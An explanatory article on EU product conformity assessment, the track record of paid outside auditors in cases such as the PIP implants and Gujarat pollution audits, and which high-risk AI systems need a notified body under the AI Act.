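# Third-party conformity assessment and external testing of AI under EU law

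## How EU product law checks safety before sale, 1985 to 2021

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets its legal requirements. In the European Union (EU), manufacturers of toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods must complete it before they sell them. Often the manufacturer does all the checking itself. For riskier products, an organisation independent of the manufacturer, called a third party, must examine the product and decide whether to issue a certificate. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the same method to AI systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. Developers of large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have other duties, which for the most capable models include evaluation and, under a voluntary code, testing by outsiders. The Act takes much of its vocabulary from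 product-safety law that dates from 1985.

### The New Approach of 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community, the EU's predecessor, tried to open its internal market by writing very detailed common technical rules that every member state had to agree to. Paul Channon, a British trade minister, told Parliament in March 1985 that the work had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

The Court of Justice had already pointed to another approach in its Cassis de Dijon judgment of 1979, which concerned a French liqueur that Germany kept off its market. The Court held that goods lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's official handbook on product law, traces the later reform to this ruling. If a state could block a product only for failing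 essential requirements, European legislation needed to contain nothing beyond those requirements. But the Court gave national authorities no reason to trust goods they had not checked themselves, and conformity assessment developed to provide that trust.

In the *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), the member states' ministers in the Council of the European Communities approved what became known as the New Approach. Under this approach, legislation should state only the essential requirements, and standards bodies should write the technical detail. For example, one essential requirement for an electric kettle is that it must not give its user a shock. A standard specifies how much current may leak from the casing and how a laboratory should measure it.

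A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Two private organisations, CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, write most of them. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but it brings a presumption of conformity. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has published a reference to the standard, authorities must presume that a product made to it meets the requirements the standard covers. If a member state or the Commission thinks a standard does not fully satisfy those requirements, it can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

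A manufacturer may also choose not to follow the standard. It must then prove that its own solution meets the essential requirements, and under the 1985 resolution it needed an independent body to attest to this. Some later product laws keep a version of that rule, so a manufacturer may need an outside assessor simply because no standard exists.

Third-party certification was the exception from the start. The resolution barred member states from setting up their own controls before sale, unless a directive for a special sector provided for them, and stated that the new system should not be read as a general requirement for third-party certification. In return, national authorities could make spot checks on goods already on the market.

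### The framework of 2008 and its menu of procedures

The New Approach gave little detail on how manufacturers should prove conformity. From 1989 onwards, the Council set out standard procedures for this, called modules. The European Commission counts about 27 directives based on the New Approach, compared with about 700 traditional directives for industrial products, but each New Approach directive covered a far wider range of goods.

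A general overhaul, the New Legislative Framework, followed on 9 July 2008 and has two main parts. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 gave accreditation and market surveillance a legal basis (a 2019 regulation has since replaced the part on market surveillance). The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) contains model articles and modules for later laws to copy, and does not bind companies directly. Parliament, the Council and the Commission committed to using it when they draft product legislation, so laws on lifts, fireworks and now AI share much of their structure. KAN reported in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* that the Commission intended to propose a revision of the framework at the end of the third quarter of 2026, as part of a "European Product Act".

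The electric kettle shows the light end of the menu. The CCPC, Ireland's consumer protection authority, lists domestic electrical appliances among the everyday goods that need a CE mark, and EU law on low-voltage equipment lets their manufacturers work without an outside assessor. The kettle's manufacturer follows module A, "internal production control":

1. It compiles technical documentation, which includes a description of the product, drawings, a risk analysis, a list of the standards it applied and its test reports.
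2. It organises production so that every kettle matches the documentation.
3. It signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on each kettle.
4. It keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years, in case an authority asks for them.

For some CE-marked products the law does not even require a test, as Danish Standards, Denmark's standards body, points out.

Gas boilers can explode or poison a household, and the compliance guide *CE Marking* uses them as its example of a product whose manufacturer cannot check safety alone. A notified body, which is an officially appointed outside assessor, first carries out a type examination (module B). The manufacturer applies to one body of its choice and declares in writing that it has applied to no other, which prevents it from applying to several and choosing the most favourable result. The assessors read the technical documentation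 and verify that the specimen boiler matches it. If the manufacturer says it followed a standard, they test whether it did so correctly. If it used a different solution, they test whether the boiler still meets the essential requirements. The body then issues a certificate or refuses one and gives detailed reasons. If the manufacturer later changes the design in a way that may affect conformity, it needs additional approval. Under a second module, a notified body continues to check either the boilers or the factory's quality system during production.

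There are eight modules, A to H, and several have variants. These combinations show the range:

| Procedure | What the manufacturer does | What the notified body does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Checks design and production itself | Nothing |
| A2 | As in A | Checks samples of the finished product at random intervals |
| B + C | Submits its design or a specimen, then keeps production in line with it | Examines and certifies the type, then leaves production to the manufacturer |
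| B + D | As in B + C, and runs a quality system for production | Certifies the type and assesses the quality system |
| G | Makes single items or small series | Verifies every individual item |
| H | Runs a quality system for both design and production | Assesses the quality system |
| H1 | As in H | Assesses the quality system and also certifies the design |

Under some of the lighter procedures, including A2, the manufacturer may use its own accredited department instead of a notified body. The department must take no part in designing, making or selling the product, and it must show the same competence and impartiality as an external body. The European Commission explains that this can suit new and complex products, where the manufacturers have the knowledge needed for testing.

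Legislators choose procedures from this menu for each type of product. Under the 2008 Decision, they should match the procedure to the risk and avoid disproportionate burdens. The Decision leaves much of the assessment to manufacturers on the grounds that whoever designed and built a product understands it in detail and is best placed to assess it. But manufacturers also want to sell their products, so EU law also relies on documentation that authorities can demand, liability for damage, outside assessors for some products, and checks after sale.

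### What the CE mark means

By applying the CE (*Conformité Européenne*) mark, a manufacturer declares that the product meets every EU rule that requires the mark. The manufacturer is solely responsible for this declaration, even if a notified body has issued a certificate. No central EU body grants permission to use the mark, according to *CE marking*, the European Union's guidance page for businesses.

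Some CE marks are followed by a four-digit number, which identifies a notified body that took part in the production phase. A product that went through modules B and C carries no number, even though a notified body examined its design. A shopper therefore cannot tell from a CE mark without a number whether anyone other than the manufacturer examined the product.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) called the system "not watertight". It found that an average of 800 products subject to CE marking had to be taken off the European market each year because they were unsafe or unhealthy, and it warned buyers of toy cars, contact lenses and bicycle helmets not to take the mark as proof of safety. The figure shows that unsafe goods reach shops with the mark on them, but it is hard to read as a failure rate because it depends on how many products authorities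 inspect and isn't measured against the far larger number on sale.

### Notified bodies, accreditation and market surveillance

A notified body is an assessment organisation that a member state has found competent and reported ("notified") to the Commission and the other member states. It may be private or state-owned. Each member state has a notifying authority, which assesses candidates and monitors notified bodies. The Commission and the other member states can object to a new body before it starts work, within two weeks if it holds an accreditation certificate and within two months if it does not.

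The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays for the assessment. To limit the manufacturer's influence, the 2008 Decision bars a notified body from consultancy work that could compromise its independence, and from tying the pay of its senior managers and assessors to the number of assessments or their results. A strict body can still lose customers to a lenient one, a problem that is also relevant to how outside auditors have performed under other laws.

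Accreditation is a check on the assessors. A national accreditation body attests that an organisation has the technical competence for a specific task, such as inspecting pressure equipment. Each member state may have only one such body, which may not operate for profit or compete with the organisations it accredits or with its counterparts abroad. Accreditation bodies also review one another at least every four years. A notifying authority can appoint an assessor without accreditation, but it must then send the Commission and the other member states evidence that the assessor is competent.

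Market surveillance follows conformity assessment. National authorities check products that are already on sale, and when they find one that breaks the rules, they tell the company to correct it, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from users. If the company does too little, the authority can ban the product from its national market and must inform the Commission and the other member states. The other states must then act too, unless someone objects within a set period, in which case the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. An authority can also act against a product that complies with every rule but is still dangerous.

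The European Commission describes this system as a chain in which product safety depends on the quality of testing, testing on the quality of the assessors, and assessors on the quality of those who appoint and accredit them. Market surveillance supports the whole chain, and a weakness in any link can undermine the rest.

### Certification, audit, evaluation and red-teaming

People often use these four words interchangeably, especially when writing about AI. Certification is an authorised body's decision, attested in writing, that a product or quality system meets fixed requirements. Under the 2008 Decision, a notified body can later suspend or withdraw its certificate.

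An audit examines how an organisation works. Auditors read records, interview staff and check whether a company follows the procedures it has committed to. Product law uses audits mainly for quality systems. A good audit result can support a certificate, but a company that follows poor procedures may still make a poor product.

Evaluation is the broadest of the terms. In product law it covers a notified body's report on its examinations and tests, and an authority's investigation of a suspect product. AI developers mostly use it for tests that measure what a model or system can do, or how often it goes wrong. Such an evaluation produces a result, and somebody else has to decide what result is good enough.

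In red-teaming, testers act as attackers or careless users and try to make the system misbehave. The term comes from military exercises and reached AI through computer security. The 2008 Decision does not use it. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are little evidence that a system is safe, because a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded.

An evaluator of a face-recognition system would measure how often it mistakes one person for another, and whether it does so more often for some groups. A red team would try to fool it with masks and printed photographs. An auditor would check whether the company retested the system after each update, as its own procedures require. A certifier would decide whether the evidence shows that the system meets the legal requirements, and grant or refuse a certificate. When a developer announces an outside "audit" of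 its model, it may well mean an evaluation or some red-teaming, neither of which gives the model the legal standing of a certified product.

### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and, among permitted systems, sets the strictest rules for those that are high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, such as robot-assisted surgery, or because of its use. *AI Act*, a European Commission overview page, lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples of high-risk uses. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider's role corresponds to the manufacturer's in product law. A deployer is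 a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, an employer that screens applicants with software it has bought is a deployer.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) recounts in *AI Act* (2025) that the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations. These models can perform a wide range of tasks and form part of many different systems. Only high-risk systems undergo conformity assessment, either by the provider itself or with a notified body, under rules that start to apply in December 2027. A general-purpose model needs no certificate or CE mark before release. But if a company builds a recruitment tool on such a model, the tool is a high-risk system, and its provider must put it through conformity assessment.

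## How outside auditors performed under other laws, 2010 to 2025

Nobody can yet measure how well outside assessors catch failures under the AI Act, because its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Other laws have relied on paid assessors for much longer. The evidence on those assessors includes a well-known fraud, an undercover investigation, a randomised trial and the first years of two newer audit laws covering software.

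### Breast implants and the Schmitt ruling

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants. The approved design specified Nusil-brand gel. In March 2010 inspectors from the French health products agency found that many implants contained a different gel, and a criminal investigation established that PIP had used it since October 2002. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, reported that nearly one million defective implants were sold worldwide and that there were 400,000 victims, most of them in Latin America.

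The implants carried a CE mark, and PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Its task resembled procedure H1 on the 2008 menu. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997, and in 2004 it also certified the implant's design, because the EU had moved breast implants into the highest risk class for medical devices. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and in that period never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported 13 checks between 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach.

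PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel when they learned that an audit was coming. The company also deleted its purchases of that gel from the purchasing database, but left the entries for Nusil, the authorised gel. These showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, recounts these findings and notes that the auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits. The auditors could have exposed the fraud by comparing Nusil purchases with the number of implants made, or by asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

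Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that an inspection of invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body, and the EU Court answered in February 2017:

- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
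- If there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. One of these is to decide whether the certificate can stand.
- The body's involvement serves to protect patients, but national law determines whether they can claim damages from it.

Several parties had argued that inspection powers were optional and that notified bodies should have broad discretion in using them. The Court accepted that these expert bodies need some discretion, but held that their obligations would be a "dead letter" if that discretion were unlimited. The ruling still leaves a gap, because a body that doesn't have to open the business records may never find a problem if the only evidence of it is there.

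National courts then reached different results. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), a company statement, counts more than 240 German decisions that dismissed claims and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims. The company maintains that its auditors received complete but false documentation from PIP, and that its role was to certify a quality system, not to test implants. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that French criminal courts found the company to be a victim of the fraud. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020), however, establishes that German law does not bar patients from suing a notified body.

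French civil courts found the certifier at fault. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the appeal court admitted 13,456 claimants and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each, or about €40 million. The court rejected another 6,205 who could not show that they had the certified model. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but overturned the order to compensate. The appeal court had held the certifier responsible for implants from April 2001, a date before the fraud began. The question of damages went to the appeal court in Lyon.

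Regulators reacted sooner than the courts. In 2013 a European Union recommendation called on notified bodies to visit manufacturers and important suppliers without notice. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, which replaced the old directive, made such visits compulsory at least once every five years. During a visit the notified body must test a sample of devices, unless it takes samples from the market instead. For the riskiest devices it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished products, a comparison nobody made at PIP. As a rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

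The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would limit unannounced audits to cases with a specific cause. It would also let notified bodies replace site visits with remote audits and, where there are no safety issues, reduce surveillance audits from once a year to once every two years. The Commission argues that the current rules impose high and often disproportionate costs.

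An AI provider could likewise show its assessor one version of a system and sell another. The assessor could check for this by comparing training records and computing bills with the technical documentation, much as PIP's auditors could have compared gel with implants. PIP was a single case of deliberate fraud, so we cannot infer from it how often notified bodies miss problems or how well they catch honest mistakes.

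### The fake hip of 2012

Two years after the PIP scandal broke, the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested notified bodies. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) describes how undercover reporters invented a metal-on-metal hip implant and named it the Changi TMH, for "Total Metal Hip". They based it on a real implant that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. At the time, 78 bodies could certify medical devices in the EU.

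At least one body was willing to accept the design. The journalists concluded that some notified bodies were more interested in attracting business than in protecting patients. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012), a companion article by the BMJ's investigations editor, contrasted the European system with that of the United States, where a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a company may sell a device. *European medical device regulation*, a joint response by the French medical journal Prescrire and several health organisations, called for a complete overhaul. It pointed to devices that companies sold in Europe even though the American agency had rejected them.

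The reporters chose which bodies to approach and used only one product, so their result can't be turned into a failure rate. But a manufacturer looking for a lenient assessor needs to find only one. The rule that a manufacturer may apply to just one notified body offers limited protection, because the manufacturer can sound out several before applying. The 2017 regulation tightened the appointment and supervision of notified bodies for medical devices in response, but still let manufacturers choose the body. Providers of AI systems will also choose their own notified body in most cases, and could sound out several first.

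### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, in western India, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement.

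All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, took part. A random 233 of them entered the new system, while the others went on choosing and paying their auditors. The description by 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, shows how the new system differed:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
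2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reporting.

Duflo and colleagues found that the old system was "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations,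 a fairly small fall relative to the differences between plants, but the reform had changed only the audits, not the pollution limits. In 2015 Gujarat's pollution control board adopted random assignment of auditors.

The plants that entered the new system were chosen at random, so differences between plants are unlikely to explain the result. An auditor who depends on the audited firm for the next contract has a reason to report what the firm wants. In Gujarat, most of the false reports disappeared when that dependence ended and someone checked the auditors' work. But the trial tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without back-checks, or how much back-checks would achieve without random assignment.

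EU product law works more like Gujarat's old system, but with more safeguards, and the AI Act adds its own independence rules. It would be wrong to assume that European notified bodies misreport at anything like the Gujarat rate. The more useful lesson is probably that back-checks work better for some requirements than for others. A second team can repeat a test of how often a face-recognition system confuses two people, just as an agency can measure a chimney's emissions again. It is much harder to check an assessment of whether a provider's arrangements for human oversight are adequate, and two competent assessors might honestly disagree.

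### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The audit centres on a number called the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of people in each race or gender category whom the tool selects, and divides it by the share in the most favoured category:

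impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ highest selection rate of any category

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although it may face claims under ordinary discrimination law.

City rules from 2023 specify what the auditor must report and which data to use. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe related problems they met when studying published audits and building software to automate them. They list the reliability of the data, the demographic groups covered and the choice of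 metrics among the points that need attention. Both work for an auditing company, so they know the practice well but also have a commercial interest in it.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers found only 19 audits in the law's first six months, and that employers have "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The title refers to cases where the students could not tell from outside whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or had concluded that the law did not cover its software.

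In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The accuracy of the published audits is unknown because nobody repeated them the way the Gujarat researchers did. The evidence does show that an audit requirement can have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and the authority rarely checks. The AI Act carries some of the same risk because providers first judge for themselves whether their system is high-risk.

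### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor must not charge a fee that depends on the result, and must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months.

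Auditors give one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, they must recommend improvements. The company then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it will not and what it has done instead.

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the work. EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a much smaller company that specialises in AI auditing. In some of the reports, the auditors reached negative conclusions about their clients.

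The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks but does not specify how effective they must be. Auditors therefore relied partly on benchmarks that the platforms themselves supplied. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford University, objected in 2024 that audits encourage platforms to turn decisions about speech into standardised processes that are easy to count and document, even if these do little for users.

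Both criticisms could apply to AI assessment, because many of the AI Act's requirements also use broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Detailed technical standards could give assessors more specific criteria to test against, but a standard that mainly requires documented procedures would still be open to Keller's objection.

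## Which high-risk AI systems need an outside assessor, as settled between 2021 and 2024

The AI Act calls for an outside assessor in only one of its eight areas of high-risk use, biometrics, and even there a provider can avoid one by following harmonised standards. In the other seven areas, providers do the whole assessment themselves. This includes hiring software, for which New York City requires an independent audit. AI inside products such as medical devices follows separate rules.

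### The Commission's reasoning in 2021

The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) made self-assessment the general rule for stand-alone systems, meaning those that are not part of a regulated product. There were hardly any experienced assessors for software that marks exams or scores borrowers, whereas those who already assessed lifts or medical devices could add AI to their work. The Commission wrote that expertise for auditing AI was "only now being accumulated" and considered thorough internal checks, backed by strong enforcement after sale, a reasonable solution for the early years.

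It made one exception, for remote biometric identification (recognising people from their faces or other bodily features without their active involvement). Providers of these systems would need a notified body unless they had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission may write when suitable standards are missing.

The final Act gives much the same reasons in recital 125, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. The recital, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, cites certifiers' experience in product safety and "the different nature of risks involved". A laboratory that knows how to test for electric shocks may not know how to test for discrimination. The recital limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase", so the legislators left room to require more of it later.

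### What Parliament and the Council changed

Neither Parliament nor the Council overturned this division in the negotiations. They argued mostly about which systems should count as high-risk.

The final Act expanded the biometric area to include emotion recognition and systems that sort people by sensitive traits such as religion, which brought both under the rule on outside assessment. In the 2021 proposal, emotion recognition was high-risk only when police or migration authorities used it, for example as a kind of lie detector. Other users only had to tell people about it. The final Act also banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

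The legislators also added an exemption. Under the 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use was high-risk. The Council wanted to leave out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to cover only systems that posed a significant risk, but a provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which then had three months to object. The final Act includes an exemption without that check, so the provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies and records its reasons.

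### The debate over self-assessment

In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for third-party assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule. The Commission had already argued against this in its proposal, on the grounds that too few people knew how to do the work. That argument was plausible in 2021, but it becomes weaker as the field gains experience.

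In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that even the biometric exception might not last, because providers of face recognition could also assess themselves once harmonised standards covered the requirements. They also objected to CEN and CENELEC writing those standards, because the two bodies have little experience of fundamental rights and industry has far more influence in them than civil society does.

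The final Act meets this objection only in part. The Commission may adopt common specifications if standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. It may also publish a standard with a restriction, in which case a notified body must assess the restricted part. But a provider of a biometric system that fully applies unrestricted standards still does not need an outside assessor.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also criticised the draft for giving people harmed by an AI system no way to complain to an authority. The final law does let anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, and it lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions that a high-risk system helped to make. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter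 #115* that the Commission is collecting feedback on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Deployers carry out these assessments themselves, so the requirement adds a second self-assessment without any outside check.

The record of outside assessors under other laws partly supports the Commission's caution. TÜV Rheinland's auditors missed the fraud at PIP for years. In Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors mostly reported what the factories wanted. A rushed requirement to hire inexperienced AI assessors might have produced many certificates without making AI systems much safer. But none of this evidence suggests that companies judge themselves more strictly than paid outsiders would, and the Gujarat trial showed that changing the design of outside assessment can improve it a great deal.

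### The eight areas of Annex III

Under Article 6(2), a stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out eight areas:

1. **Biometrics:** remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition.
2. **Critical infrastructure:** safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
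3. **Education and training:** deciding on admission, evaluating learning, assessing what level of education suits a person, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students.
4. **Employment:** recruiting and selecting people, and managing them at work.
5. **Essential services:** deciding on public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls.
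6. **Law enforcement:** assessing the risk that someone will become a victim or offend, lie detection, evaluating evidence, and profiling during investigations.
7. **Migration, asylum and border control:** lie detection, assessing the risks posed by travellers, examining applications, and identifying people.
8. **Justice and democracy:** assisting judges, and influencing elections or referendums.

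The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so a system in one of these areas is not high-risk under the annex if its use is unlisted. For example, the list does not include software that a school uses to plan its bus routes.

The provider defines an AI system's intended purpose through its instructions, contracts and advertising taken together. If a company markets an AI assistant for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. For example, terms of service that forbid using the assistant for recruitment would not be enough if the company's advertisements show it ranking job applicants.

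Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider also cannot avoid the classification by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless. The draft guidelines treat the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and they apply the same principle to AI agents that work together.

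### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use is exempt if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned visa documents into text or marking exact duplicates.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
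- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim.

All four describe systems that should have little influence on the outcome, so the draft guidelines interpret them narrowly. A program that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" can't, because that labelling is already part of assessing the case.

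A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Many of the uses in Annex III are forms of profiling, so the exemption is probably narrower in practice than the four conditions suggest.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. Under the draft guidelines, the provider should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, name the condition it relies on and give reasons, and show that the system does no profiling. Authorities can ask for this documentation at any time.

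The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both duties but shortened the database entry, so providers no longer have to include a summary of their grounds. Outsiders can see which condition a provider has claimed, but will find it harder to judge whether the claim is right.

A provider that wrongly claims its system is not high-risk escapes the conformity assessment and almost all the other duties for high-risk systems, and nobody has to check its reasoning before the system goes on sale. A market surveillance authority can later reclassify the system, order corrections, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to get round the rules. Catching mistaken claims therefore depends largely on whether authorities read the register and ask questions. New York's experience is not encouraging, because state auditors found many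 potential breaches that the city had missed.

### When a notified body is compulsory

Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system. For areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, paragraph 2 requires internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. These areas include consequential uses, such as estimating whether a suspect will reoffend or helping to examine an asylum claim.

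For biometric systems, paragraph 1 lets the provider choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 43* lists four cases in which it must use a notified body:

- Harmonised standards do not exist and common specifications are not available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
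- Common specifications exist in place of missing standards, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published a standard with a restriction. The notified body then has to assess only the restricted part.

This rule descends from the 1985 rule that a manufacturer who departs from the standard needs an independent body to vouch for its solution. Whether a system needs outside assessment therefore depends as much on which standards are available as on how dangerous the system is. According to EPRS, only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. Providers of biometric systems would have to go to a notified body if the rules applied today, but most may never need one if a full set of standards arrives before December 2027.

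The 2026 amendment did not change these two paragraphs. *Article 43* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which shows the old and new wording together, marks changes only in paragraph 3, on regulated products.

The provider may normally choose any notified body. But for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions, the Act requires a market surveillance authority to act as the notified body. For national police and migration authorities, this will usually be the data protection authority or another body that meets similar conditions of independence. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

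Secrecy is a likely reason for this rule, though Article 43 does not state one. A full assessment may expose watchlists and investigative methods that the police would not want to share with a private company. When police or migration authorities develop such systems themselves, the Act also protects secrecy by requiring the technical documentation to stay on their premises and allowing only market surveillance staff with security clearance to see it. A public authority also does not need repeat business from the police. But the authority that approved a system must later supervise it, and may be reluctant to find fault with its own decision.

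The exception covers only biometric systems. A program that predicts reoffending falls in area 6, so its provider uses internal control even if the provider is a police force.

### Three systems under the rule

A CV-screening tool might compare applications with a job description and give recruiters the five best candidates. Selecting applicants is a listed use in area 4. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but the draft guidelines still treat such a tool as high-risk because its scores are a main input to the decision. The exemption does not apply, because scoring people's suitability for a job is profiling. The provider therefore carries out internal control, and no outsider checks whether the tool ranks women or disabled applicants lower.

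A recruitment tool that only converted CVs into a common format and sorted degrees into standard categories could be exempt from the high-risk rules, because its work could count as preparatory. The provider would then document and register it. A program that writes job descriptions is also exempt if the recruiter supplies the tasks and required skills, but not if the program itself determines which skills the job needs.

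A call centre wants software that detects from customers' voices when they are becoming angry. The provider first has to check whether the Act bans the software, as it normally would if the call centre used it on its own employees. When used on customers, the software is high-risk under area 1 because it infers emotions from biometric data. Software that judged the tone of customers' emails would fall outside this category because typed text isn't biometric data. A camera that detects drowsy drivers would also fall outside it, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

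The provider may assess the call-centre software itself only if it has fully applied the relevant standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. That assessment could be difficult, because the draft guidelines express serious concerns about whether emotion recognition has a sound scientific basis. An assessor can verify that the provider measured accuracy correctly, but people show anger in different ways, so it may be hard to establish whether a person was actually angry.

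If the provider built the software on its own general-purpose model, the 2026 amendment generally puts the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission, in charge of any compulsory third-party assessment. The Commission then assigns the work to a notified body, and the provider pays. For this small group of products, providers can no longer choose their own assessor, which was one of the weaknesses of the older system.

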